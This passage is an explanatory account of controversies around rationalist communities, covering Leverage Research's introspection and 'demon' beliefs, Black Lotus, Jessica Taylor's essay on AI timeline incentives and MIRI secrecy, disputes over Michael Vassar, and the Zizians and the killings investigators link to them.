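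In 2014 Leverage added belief reporting, a way of testing whether someone believes a statement or its opposite. As Brennan describes it, the person forms a firm intention to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. The risk is that people mistake a passing mood for a discovery about what they believe. Someone irritated with their partner might report not loving them, take the report seriously and end the relationship.

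Members combined these tools in "debugging" sessions, which could last six or even ten hours. The anonymous friend says that paid members had to train others and attend sessions with a trainer who both acted as their therapist and judged their work. This put members who wanted to keep a fear private from their manager in an awkward position. Brennan heard of trainers who broke people down in these sessions while losing sleep to panic attacks from their own sessions. By 2016 recruiters were reading candidates a list of side effects that included shaking, severe depression and paranoia. Most members thought these harms were minor compared with what they hoped to gain.

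### Bodywork and "demons"

Around 2016 the researchers began to find parts of their minds where it was hard to focus. They called the boundary "the partition" and looked for a way past it. One of their funders had already introduced several of them to an energy healer. Alterman arrived at the healer's session expecting nonsense, but ended up on the floor in a trance while his colleagues wept and shook. In 2017 the same funder sent them a teacher of "bodywork", a practice of light touch that was supposed to shift a person's mental state. A former member recalls the teacher claiming he could heal or cause cancer. Laurenson, who uses a pseudonym for the teacher, received no reply from him.

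Bodywork soon became a major part of the psychology programme. In one popular method, one colleague charted a person while another touched them and tried to sense ideas the person was unaware of holding. Emily Crotteau, who was considered the most gifted at this, grew worried about the after-effects and called a safety meeting on 4 July 2018. She listed symptoms including fever, nausea and bad headaches, her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes, and she recommended slowing down. She says Anders then rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

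Money was also a factor, because bodywork impressed funders quickly. The year before, Anders had promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people of outstanding ability in some discipline.

By then some members were seeing things in their mind's eye that seemed to have a will of their own. Anders once pictured a warehouse full of conveyor belts during a session, and two colleagues told him they had found the same warehouse. Members called such things "intention objects", and some preferred the word "demons". Brennan traces this to the not especially strange idea that mental habits can spread between people through tiny facial expressions and other signals nobody notices. "Demon" started out as a metaphor for such a habit. Over time many researchers came to think that the occult was a real and powerful way of influencing the subconscious.

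Some of Freeman's colleagues thought they could read information off a person from several feet away. He suggested they test this by trying to tell whether someone was behind a wall. They brought him examples, but he could always think of some ordinary way they might have known. He still believes they were investigating something real and would have worked it out with more time.

The most damaging idea was that intention objects were contagious. Members of at least two subgroups adopted it in late 2018, and several months of acute paranoia followed, which former members call the Intention War. Tee Barnett's colleagues told him he was passing objects to them like germs, whether or not he could sense it, and asked him to stay away from a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup. Because people could supposedly carry an object without feeling anything, nobody could prove they were free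 of them. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, built a model in which the objects spread like a virus by exploiting particular emotional weaknesses, and he concluded that people could become immune by working on those weaknesses. The treatment was therefore more introspection, which was how members had first found the objects.

### Factions and the end of the first Leverage

Leverage had always been a loose federation of small teams that kept their research secret from one another and from outsiders. When one team began to believe in hostile objects, the others were badly placed to tell its members that nothing was happening. Old quarrels over status and romance made things worse. Anders had long had open relationships at Leverage, and in April 2018 one of his employees discovered that he was secretly involved with another colleague. Anders told Laurenson it was "the worst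 thing I've done". According to Brennan, even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries meant working around someone's beliefs about magic, and the factions ended up fighting each other with occult rituals.

Brennan's interviewees said that teams with goals in the outside world, such as the one behind a cryptocurrency called Reserve, tended to stay functional. People inside Leverage recognised that the teams doing ten-hour debugging sessions were more cult-like. This makes sense, because a team whose product nobody wants will fail whatever its members believe, and a team that studies its own members gets no such correction. But interviews can't show whether the type of work made the difference, because people who were coping well may have preferred to build a company, and those in distress had more reason to work on their own minds. Leverage also disliked firing anyone and moved misfits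 from team to team, so some people stayed who would have been better off leaving.

On 30 June 2019 Anders called everyone together in the room where staff photographs showed who worked with whom. He told them the project had stopped doing its job and, in tears, began to take the photographs down. Most members had a month's notice and soon moved on to other projects.

Hesketh-Rowe's explanation later that year was that the teams needed more central direction, but many people had joined precisely because there was so little. Leverage's 2023 history also cites inexperienced leadership, including Anders's own lack of management skill, and adds that the intention research was dividing the teams and seemed to be harming some researchers. This later account fits much better with what former members describe. Anders still runs a smaller Leverage, which studies how sciences develop in their early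 stages.

### Zoe Curzi's account and the replies

The public heard little about any of this until October 2021, when a former researcher, Zoe Curzi, published a long essay about her time at Leverage. In the passages Laurenson quotes, Curzi describes months of near-constant terror that other people would invade her mind. She prayed for hours most nights to get rid of "demons" she thought she had caught from colleagues. She also reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress, described séances, and said she believed at least one person had suffered a psychotic break.

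Former colleagues sympathised with Curzi but disagreed about the facts. Some agreed that people had used the word "séance" but thought she had misrepresented the activity. One person from her working group said many of her details were the opposite of what had happened. Laurenson tracked down the person most likely to be the one with the supposed breakdown. That person denied having had one, and their boss had noticed nothing wrong. The 2014 visitor did vouch for much of Curzi's account, but had left years before anyone at Leverage spoke of demons.

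Leverage accepts that Curzi had a bad time but disputes much of the substance of her essay. Anders responded with an internal inquiry, which estimated in a 2022 report that three to five of about 45 people had had very negative experiences and that most had had generally positive ones. Leverage now says its mistakes included disdain for conventional wisdom and too much faith in psychological solutions. Anders told Laurenson that he had reasoned much less well during that period, possibly because of the experiments.

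Crotteau and Dama, who have since married, took part in the inquiry and now say it "whitewashed" what happened. Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive. The inquiry's estimate looks low. Leverage names two people in that group, Curzi and a former member called Cathleen who has written in the project's defence. Crotteau and Dama would make four, and Laurenson says some others also feel they haven't fully recovered. Laurenson is friends with several former members and thinks there may be something to the talk of demons, so she is not neutral. But she sympathises with Leverage's research as well as with the people it hurt, and she reports both sides in detail.

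The anonymous friend knew people who felt severely harmed and others who thought the whole thing had been deeply worthwhile. Some outsiders said a few charting sessions had helped them greatly, while members who charted a great deal reported feeling fragmented in a way that was hard to reverse. The amount of charting may have mattered as much as the method. Leverage now thinks human self-improvement is broadly safe to explore, partly because it turned out to be so difficult.

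### Black Lotus

Black Lotus had far less theory than Leverage. Its members drew on several frameworks, including *Mage: The Ascension*, a roleplaying game about magicians who bend reality to their will. The frameworks were supposed to help members see through social norms and act with agency. Members saw Dill as the person who understood the frameworks best, which gave him a great deal of control over everyone else.

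Some followers came to believe that Dill was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. By Brennan's account, they reasoned that if curing him would do the world that much good, no amount of their time, money or emotional energy was too much to spend on it, and the same logic extended to sex. The argument doesn't depend on any view about AI, since any sufficiently large promised benefit could support it, and Brennan mentions no such view in Dill's teaching. This promise also had an advantage for Dill, because only he could say whether he was feeling better.

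Dill also taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men act mostly to get sex and women to get resources for their children. When an outsider was popular or respected, Dill would explain whom that person was exploiting. One former member told Brennan that this outlook did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust anyone afterwards. If a follower objected to something he had done, Dill would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector.

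Others remember the camp with gratitude. One still cherishes the times when Dill was away. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days running a crew and discovered that he was good at it.

Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist", though at least one supporter says the accusations against him are invented. People still disagree about how much CFAR knew before it banned him. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion, one commenter repeated an allegation that CFAR's leaders had known of serious harm and tolerated it. Another replied that CFAR had said it did not know, acted quickly once it did, and should have found out sooner. One of CFAR's leaders wrote in the same thread that she should have understood much sooner what was going on with Dill.

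## What did critics around Michael Vassar say about AI timelines?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a friend of Michael Vassar who had worked on AI risk as a researcher at MIRI, argued that people predicted that AI would arrive soon largely because such predictions brought them money and influence. She had a point about the incentives, but AI has since advanced much faster than she expected. In 2021 she wrote that short timelines and secrecy at MIRI had contributed to her psychotic episode, but some rationalists blamed Vassar instead.

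### Vassar and his friends

Vassar, who once ran MIRI under its old name, later became one of its sternest critics. In October 2021, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called the people around Vassar "Vassarites" in a comment on Taylor's essay *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He said they believed that normal society is corrupt, conformist and traumatising, and that people need to "jailbreak" themselves from it. Someone who has shared a house with Vassar replied that there was no formal group, though Vassar had introduced many of these people to each other. Alexander didn't want to call them a cult, since they probably wouldn't meet some of the usual criteria.

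Taylor describes Vassar as a collaborator, and says in her follow-up essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (December 2021), that nobody gave her more helpful information in 2017. She writes about "mutual friends" and shares much of Vassar's view of institutions, but she doesn't call herself a Vassarite and she disputes most of what Alexander says the group believes.

These friends mainly shared a suspicion of institutions. Taylor cites *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers, and says Vassar thinks people inside institutions commonly play zero-sum games, in which one person can gain only if another loses. According to participants in the 2021 discussion, Vassar argued that effective altruist organisations don't do what they tell donors they do, that their estimates of cost-effectiveness are biased, and that people who want to do good shouldn't hand their judgement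 over to them. When Covid-19 arrived, Vassar worked on getting protective equipment to prisoners and thought that effective altruists were achieving relatively little.

The same criticism applied to organisations working on AI risk, and it didn't require anyone to be lying on purpose. Ben Hoffman, a friend of Taylor and Vassar who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, stressed that people aren't always conscious of their own bad intentions.

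Some of the people they criticised later admitted part of this. Anna Salamon, who had led CFAR, wrote in reply to Taylor that she had chosen what to say "in a way that was more manipulative than I let on". She said she had also held back information to keep control of CFAR's plans, and thought her colleagues went along partly because the work made them all feel important. Taylor reports that Nate Soares, her boss at MIRI, admitted to posting "political banalities" on its blog. On the other hand, MIRI announced in 2020 that the research it had been most excited about since 2017 had made limited progress, which an organisation set on fooling its donors would probably not have done.

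Vassar's own views on AI are less clear, because neither Taylor nor Alexander quotes him on when superintelligence might arrive or how likely it is to kill everyone. Taylor reports that MIRI's leaders thought everyone would probably die within twenty years, whereas Vassar doubted that such dysfunctional institutions could coordinate well enough to do that much harm. Another person who had talked with Vassar believed he accepted that alignment was a real problem but objected to the work people were doing on it.

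If Taylor has reported the argument correctly, it doesn't rebut MIRI's position. A single company could build a superintelligence without coordinating with anyone, and companies that can't cooperate will find it harder to agree to stop.

### The argument of "The AI Timelines Scam"

Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* begins with an unnamed AI organisation that expected human-level AI within twenty years. The organisation kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would make AI arrive even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it. Taylor said she had highly suggestive evidence for her view but no proof.

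Her first premise is that predicting AI soon helps project leaders raise money. To get a large grant, they have to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is achievable soon. Her example is the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that scientists would be able to simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union put up about €1.3 billion, but by 2013 many people already considered the project a failure.

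Taylor then argues that fear of a rival has the same effect. During the Cold War, the US Air Force justified building more nuclear weapons by claiming that the Soviet Union was ahead. In 1982 Japan started a ten-year project to build intelligent computers, which cost about $400 million and is widely thought to have failed. Taylor treats the fear it aroused as a precedent for an "AI gap". She had heard similar reasoning from people worried about AI risk, who said that DeepMind or China would build human-level AI soon and wouldn't make it safe, so "we" had to get there first and plan in private.

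Her third premise is that the field punishes people who say AI is far off, so nobody corrects the exaggeration. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that their methods were inadequate. When the psychologist Gary Marcus made similar complaints about deep learning, the method behind modern AI, critics told him that everyone already knew about the problems or that he should propose an alternative.

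Taylor concluded that people's stated timelines were systematically too short. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected human-level AI within ten years. She chose the word "scam" deliberately, though she didn't think it mattered much how aware anyone was of the deception. She pointed out that Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme would have worked the same way whether or not he admitted to himself what it was.

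Even if all three premises are true, they show only which way people's statements are biased. A forecast also depends on how good the technical arguments are. Taylor said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical case for early AI had merit. But she left most of the discussion of that case to Marcus, so her essay relies on a judgement she doesn't defend in it.

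### The replies in 2019

Alexander objected that he could imagine an equally convincing essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Most people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so he could infer little about them from business incentives. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities had even more reason to exaggerate, because a very dangerous technology creates demand for their advice.

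Others thought Taylor had the direction wrong, and that the pressure was toward long timelines. AI had been through several "winters", when funding fell after inflated promises failed, and many researchers feared causing another. One commenter said that in 2019 long timelines were the respectable view, and listed prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had said that human-level AI was far away. Taylor agreed that there was also pressure to hold mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but thought people could account for both pressures.

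Taylor's evidence about critics was also weaker than it looked. Dreyfus's opponents thought AI was close, but Marcus's mostly held nearly the opposite view, that he was attacking a claim no serious researcher made. Zachary Lipton, a professor whose reply to Marcus she had quoted, agreed that some people used talk of human-level AI irresponsibly but said she had taken him out of context. Taylor apologised and linked to his explanation.

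A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended secrecy with an analogy. If someone argues in public that terrorists could never make biological weapons, an expert who knows how to make them can't refute this without publishing instructions, so the expert stays silent and the public hears only one side. People with private reasons to expect AI soon may be in the same position. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which forecasters publish their dates and say roughly how much of their reasoning is private. That seems to me the right standard for any forecaster, because outsiders can check a date later even if they never see the argument for it.

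One critic also pointed to a document that gave a 99% chance that human-level AI would need more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of training as the program AlphaZero needed games of Go. The critic put the chance nearer to 50%. Taylor replied that learning to act strategically in the world over about a month is much harder than learning a single game.

### How the essay has aged

The forecast looks poor in December 2026. Deep-learning systems now do research-level mathematics and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2019 a twenty-year timeline seemed like an obvious lie to Taylor's colleague, but many people in the industry, including Hassabis, would now call it slow. One participant in the original discussion returned six years later and wrote that the "AI boosters" had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

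In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalls hearing in early 2017 that a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was five to fifteen years away. It had not arrived by 2022, the early end of that range, but the late end, 2032, is close to what many AI safety leaders now expect.

None of this refutes the claim about incentives, because a person with something to sell can still be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within some period, and an expert then says that it will. If the expert would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the reader should go up to about 53%. If incentives raise the 20% for false claims to 60%, the reader should go up only to about 27%. If the expert would say so equally often either way, the reader should stay at 20%. This kind of bias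 makes testimony weaker evidence, but it is no reason to think AI is further away than one thought before hearing it.

Money was available for people worried about AI. According to Bloomberg's 2023 investigation, excerpted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*, the funder Open Philanthropy increased its grants for protecting the long-term future from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021. It gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2019, the year of Taylor's essay. These sums don't show that anyone claimed a shorter timeline to get funding, since funders may have found the arguments convincing. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who had run a leading effective altruist organisation before joining Leverage, told Bloomberg that people deferred to high-status colleagues on AI risk because they wanted to belong. This kind of social pressure is more ordinary than a scam and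 probably more common.

Taylor's point about rivals has held up better. She reports that MIRI's leaders told her DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if given good reasons, so it made sense for MIRI to develop precursors to human-level AI itself. (Soares says he meant that persuading people might take too long.) MIRI now opposes anyone building superintelligence, though it is just as worried as before. Believing in short timelines therefore never required racing to build AI or trusting those who do, and Taylor is right to recommend suspicion of any institution that claims otherwise.

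### Taylor's account of working at MIRI

Taylor turned down a job at Google to join MIRI in 2015 and left in June 2017. She says the organisation became very secretive as its leaders' timelines shortened. It told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, since anyone with a secret project would then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would connect people with similar projects.

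Taylor doubted that human-level AI was coming soon, and says people tried hard to change her mind. One person in the community told her that to disagree she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would reject this way of arguing. Others discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, saying that an open discussion among rationalists would make AI come sooner, which would be more dangerous.

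In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed and that someone only had to put them together. He wouldn't explain how, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She had a master's degree from Stanford and found the request absurd. Soares later said he hadn't thought it very likely that the pieces existed, and hadn't expected either of them to come up with a working design. Taylor still thinks her interpretation was reasonable at the time.

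Her broader complaint is that this secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge MIRI. MIRI asked a great deal of donors and staff on the grounds that it was extraordinarily important, but withheld the evidence for this as dangerous, along with the evidence that would have shown whether the secrecy was necessary. She is describing from the inside the organisation she described at the start of her 2019 essay. MIRI may still have had good secrets, but her argument shows why donors had only its leaders' word for it.

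The job also involved thinking about extremely bad outcomes, including an AI that tortures astronomical numbers of people. Taylor came to think she might cause immense harm by default. She imagined a MIRI executive assassinating her for speaking out, although she says she would have bet heavily against it and calls the fantasy a cognitive error.

Taylor's psychotic episode began in September and October 2017, a few months after she left. She took a psychedelic drug and then went three nights without sleep. Friends looked after her at home for about a week, during which she became catatonic. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She asks whether this is surprising in someone who had spent over a year hearing that a blog post might help destroy the world.

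It isn't very surprising as an account of what the delusions were about, but it is less certain as an account of why Taylor became psychotic, since drugs and lack of sleep can both bring on psychosis in people with ordinary jobs. Taylor accepts that there were many causes. She thinks the frightening ideas harmed her mostly because she couldn't discuss them, and says that talking about what happened has made her calmer. She also enjoyed much of the research and doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

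Taylor argued that most of what people criticised at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, and counted at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in their immediate social circle. Someone who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR disagreed and said the harm at Leverage was more widespread and of a different kind.

### Alexander's explanation and the objections to it

In his comment on the first essay, Alexander wrote that most or perhaps all of the people in Taylor's cluster of psychoses had been involved with Vassar or with the Zizians. He accused Vassar of making people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and convincing them to take a lot of drugs. He also said Vassar's friends mostly treated borderline psychosis as a success and discouraged people from getting treatment when it got worse. Alexander admitted he lacked hard evidence for all of this. He didn't think Vassar caused psychosis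 on purpose, and said Vassar had always been very kind to him.

Many readers found Alexander's comment more persuasive than the essay. By December the essay's score on LessWrong had fallen from over 200 to 61, while the comment's score stood at 382. Yudkowsky thought that leaving Vassar out of the essay was a serious omission.

Taylor replied that before she knew Vassar well, she had already tried psychedelics and felt that people around her were acting harmfully. She knew of two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic without talking much to Vassar or LaSota. Three other people who had been psychotic commented on her first essay. One said Vassar had nothing to do with their psychosis, and another said he had told them off for taking drugs so casually. The third had been fixated on Vassar but had barely spoken to him.

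The claim that Vassar welcomed psychosis also conflicts with a message he sent to a friend in October 2017, while Taylor was ill. Asking about the details of her breakdown, he wrote, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." Taylor says Vassar does think mental states slightly in the direction of psychosis can help people think, but this is a much weaker view than welcoming psychosis. She also says that friends who were in touch with Vassar eventually decided she should go to hospital. Some evidence also supports Alexander. One commenter remembered people in Vassar's circle often talking about how bad involuntary psychiatric commitment was, which could have made someone in a crisis less willing to accept help.

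Taylor's most interesting objection was that Alexander's theory resembled the ones he found ridiculous at Leverage. Its members had avoided colleagues who they thought were passing on harmful mental objects, and now rationalists wanted to keep vulnerable people away from Vassar because talking to him might drive them mad. Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward", but answered that people do sometimes fall under a leader's influence in ways that ordinary reasoning doesn't correct, or cults wouldn't exist. That is surely true, but it doesn't show whether Vassar had this kind of influence.

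Rumour made the question harder to settle. *The Speed of Rumor* (2022) describes someone in the community saying that Vassar encouraged people to take high doses of psychedelics. The writer replied that Vassar had suggested only ordinary doses to them. The other person then remembered that the story had been about someone who took high doses, and had not said that Vassar encouraged this. Another source of error, as a commenter on Taylor's second essay pointed out, is that people who repeatedly help friends through breakdowns are likely to be blamed when one goes badly.

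Alexander soon added a correction to his comment. After talking to Vassar, who rejected his account, he wrote that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, but that Vassar might not have been a central member of the group. He still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had spread through it and done harm, which Vassar denied. After Taylor's second essay, he said he generally agreed with her facts about Vassar, though not with many of her interpretations. He now thought Vassar's ideas and psychedelics might have contributed to her illness but were not its only cause.

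Salamon, who in 2019 had supported keeping Vassar away from the community, also changed her mind. She later apologised in a comment reposted in the discussion of *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg News*. The reposted comment replaces the name with "X", but the person who reposted it says it is about Vassar. Salamon called the ostracism unjust and said one reason for it was that he kept criticising the institutions she and others were trying to hold together. She said she hadn't disclosed or fully recognised this reason at the time.

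## Who are the Zizians, and what are they accused of?

The Zizians are a small group, mostly transgender or non-binary and many of them programmers, who gathered around the blogger Ziz LaSota as she fell out with the rationalist community. Since November 2022, six people have died in events that investigators connect with the group. Prosecutors have charged five people over those deaths, but not LaSota, who is in jail awaiting trial on a gun charge. None of the murder cases seems to have reached trial yet.

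### From AI risk to a tugboat

LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to work on AI risk. She had a degree in computer engineering from the University of Alaska, had interned at NASA and had dropped out of a master's course. She had read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and a lot of LessWrong. Plenty of people arrived with similar backgrounds, and many of them complained about the rent.

Her solution was to live on the water. She and some fellow effective altruists first lived on sailboats in the Berkeley Marina, and in 2017 she began recruiting for the Rationalist Fleet. The group bought a Second World War tugboat, renamed it *Caleb* and sailed it from Alaska to Pillar Point Harbor, down the coast from San Francisco. They struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. Some of them moved into trailers and converted box trucks.

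Curtis Lind, who kept a boat in the same harbour, let them live on a lot he owned in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. They had been trying to escape Bay Area rents, but Lind became their landlord, and the first of the six deaths followed a dispute with him over unpaid rent.

### The break with CFAR and MIRI

LaSota went to CFAR events in these years, and some staff found her alarming. She believed, among other things, that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values and genders. Anna Salamon tried to keep her out of a fellowship because of her beliefs and her behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota.

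LaSota and her friends, in turn, accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women. They also said that donors' money had gone to pay off a former staff member who had accused MIRI's leaders of statutory rape and a cover-up, and that the people trying to make AI friendly to humans didn't care what happened to animals.

LaSota's complaint about animals is mostly a disagreement about ethics, and it had some basis, since MIRI described friendly AI in terms of what was good for humanity. Her claim that CFAR discriminated against trans women is hard to assess because its staff had other reasons for excluding her. One CFAR employee in turn accused LaSota of seeking out isolated and vulnerable trans women as recruits.

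The accusation about money is the most serious. LaSota's friends were repeating a former employee's allegation, and no prosecution is known to have followed. A payment would not show that the allegation was true, because organisations also pay to settle false accusations. But the Zizians believed that one should never give in to a threat, so they would have seen paying as a betrayal whether or not the allegation was true.

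In November 2019, LaSota, Emma Borhanian and two others took these grievances to CFAR's reunion at a retreat in Occidental, California. The protesters wore robes and masks, which some of the people inside found threatening. After a 911 call, the police wrongly believed that the protesters had guns. A group of children was also on the site for another event. Officers then mistook a maintenance worker for a fifth protester with a hatchet and sent in a SWAT team to evacuate the site.

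The four protesters accused CFAR's staff of "swatting" them, or making a false report to send armed police after them. A person frightened by masked strangers blocking the way out could also make a false report by mistake. The protesters sued Sonoma County, alleging that officers had wrongfully arrested them, used excessive force, withheld their medication and mocked them for being transgender. A court dismissed the suit.

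Of the four, Borhanian is dead, Alexander Leatham is awaiting trial over her death, and LaSota is in federal custody. The fourth pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges in 2026 and says they broke off contact with the others in 2022, before the attack on Lind. Nobody has linked that person to any of the killings.

### The name, and the people who reject it

After the protest, an anonymous rationalist published a page coining the word "Zizians" and calling them a cult. LaSota's lawyers say in court filings that she avoids the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, Associated Press).

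Whether the Zizians are a group depends on whom one counts. By February 2026, seven people with ties to LaSota were in jail in three states, according to *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, another Associated Press report, published by The Independent. Police had arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank together in Maryland. Those three were preparing a joint defence, as members of a group might, but Blank's lawyer was also trying to distance him from the other two, arguing that the company he kept was no reason to hold him. As far as anyone knows, Maximilian Snyder's connection to the others was mostly that he had read LaSota's blog.

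Some of the connections go beyond shared opinions. Prosecutors say Zajko bought the guns used in the Vermont shooting. A marriage licence links Snyder, who is accused of killing Lind, to Teresa Youngblut, who is accused of killing a Border Patrol agent three days later. These links help explain why investigators treat the cases together, but they don't show that anyone ordered the killings or that everyone who knew LaSota knew about them.

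| Deaths | Date and place | Charged | Response | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian | 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Suri Dao, Alexander Leatham | Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty; Leatham's has not commented | Trial set for January 2027 |
| Richard and Rita Zajko | 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Michelle Zajko | Denies any involvement | Charged in June 2026 |
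| Curtis Lind | 17 January 2025, Vallejo, California | Maximilian Snyder | His lawyer has not commented | Awaiting trial |
| David Maland, Ophelia Bauckholt | 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | Pleaded not guilty | Federal death penalty case, still at the evidence-sharing stage |

### The attack on Curtis Lind and his murder

Lind's tenants allegedly stopped paying rent during the Covid-19 pandemic and put locks on trailers that he had intended for other people. He sued them for the unpaid rent. One of them allegedly pulled a knife on him, and he began to carry a pistol.

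On 15 November 2022, by Lind's account, they called him over to fix a water leak. Then a group of them hit him on the head, stabbed him about fifty times and ran him through with a samurai sword. Lind, who was 80, lost the sight of one eye, but when he came to he shot two of the people there, killing Borhanian, who was 31, and wounding Leatham.

Prosecutors charged Leatham and Dao with murdering Borhanian, although Lind had shot her. They relied on California's felony murder law, arguing that the attack had led Lind to fire in self-defence. Police contacted LaSota during the investigation and did not charge her. LaSota had officially been dead for three months, since Borhanian reported in August that LaSota had drowned in a boating accident. The authorities now allege that LaSota faked her death to escape the charges from the 2019 protest.

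The court has postponed the trial several times, and by February 2026 the proceedings against Dao were on hold while it considered whether Dao was fit to stand trial. In October 2026 a judge added a further charge against Leatham over an alleged escape attempt. Briefly's *'Zizian' suspect to face charges in escape attempt from Solano County jail* describes testimony from an officer who had driven Leatham to the Vallejo courthouse and opened the vehicle door to let Leatham out.

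The delay may have led to Lind's death. He was due to be an important witness, and on 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death outside his property in Vallejo. Prosecutors charged Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, and allege that he killed Lind to stop him from testifying. If they are right, the killing had little to do with artificial intelligence, at least directly.

### The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko

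Six weeks after the attack on Lind, someone shot and killed Michelle Zajko's parents at their home in Chester Heights, near Philadelphia. State police found the bodies on 2 January 2023 when they went to check on the couple. Zajko had begun talking to LaSota in 2022, and Borhanian's death had drawn them closer.

For three and a half years the authorities called Zajko a person of interest but charged nobody. On 24 June 2026 the Delaware County district attorney, Tanner Rouse, charged her with two counts of first-degree murder, along with conspiracy and burglary. Rouse said she had not acted alone but that he didn't know who had helped her.

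His account of the evidence begins with a text message from Zajko's mother. Zajko had fallen out with her parents, and her mother wrote to apologise on New Year's Eve, Zajko's thirtieth birthday, but got no answer. Hours later, a neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and at least two people getting out. A voice called "Mom!", and the Zajkos had only one child. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group* (2026) reports that the word became clear only after federal officials enhanced the sound, and that the two people left after nine minutes.

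The most direct physical link between Zajko and the killings is a pair of shell casings. In ABC News' *Woman charged in 2022 New Year's Eve murder of parents* (2026), Rouse says ballistics evidence from the house matched casings from the back yard of Zajko's Vermont home, where he believes she had been practising. Investigators also say they found a list of what had gone wrong in the killings, including the failure to pick up the casings. Zajko's phone stayed in Vermont that night. Rouse told reporters there was no doubt she was involved, but also said "we don't have a smoking gun". Police have never found the weapon.

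Zajko denies everything. "I didn't murder my parents," she wrote in an open letter in April 2025, and in court filings she has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. Anyone who accepts that theory would need to explain why the gun was not in the house and who the two visitors were. The list is even harder to explain innocently, if Rouse has described it accurately. But the public has only the prosecutor's summary of it, and no defence lawyer has yet cross-examined anyone about it.

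In January 2023, police searching for the murder weapon found LaSota, who had been thought dead, along with Zajko and Blank at a hotel near Philadelphia. They questioned Zajko and released her, and she disappeared, leaving behind a car with $40,000 in it. They charged LaSota with disorderly conduct and obstructing the investigation. She spent several months in jail until a judge lowered her bail, and by the end of 2023 she had stopped turning up to court.

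### The shooting in Vermont

Ophelia Bauckholt, whom court papers call Felix, was a German mathematician who had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics. She worked as a trader at a firm in New York. She became interested in the rationalists after a CFAR event in 2019. She quit her job in 2023 and stopped speaking to her friends that autumn. Youngblut, who is from Washington state, cut off her own friends in May 2024.

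In January 2025 a hotel employee in northern Vermont told police that the pair had checked in wearing black tactical clothing and that Youngblut seemed to be carrying a gun. Federal agents watched them for about a week. On 20 January, Border Patrol agents stopped their car on Interstate 91, near the Canadian border. Prosecutors say that Youngblut got out and fired without warning, and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. Maland died. An agent shot Bauckholt, who also died, and Youngblut was wounded.

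The defence disputes the official account of what led to the shooting. Law enforcement said the agents wanted to check Bauckholt's immigration status because a database wrongly listed her visa as expired. But according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), Youngblut's lawyer, Steven Barth, wrote in a July motion that the agents already knew the visa was valid. He says they had held the car for more than half an hour before deciding to remove the two by force, on suspicion of "alien smuggling". He also says that some of the officers hired lawyers right after the shooting, which delayed their interviews, and that the government has not preserved messages and surveillance records as it had promised.

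If Barth is right, the agents turned a routine check into a confrontation with little justification, and a jury deciding whether to impose the death penalty might consider that. It would not by itself show who fired first. Zajko makes the much stronger claim that the government is framing Youngblut, and says the police arrested her, LaSota and Blank in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut's name. A more ordinary explanation for the arrests is that a landowner had found strangers living in box trucks on his property and called the police.

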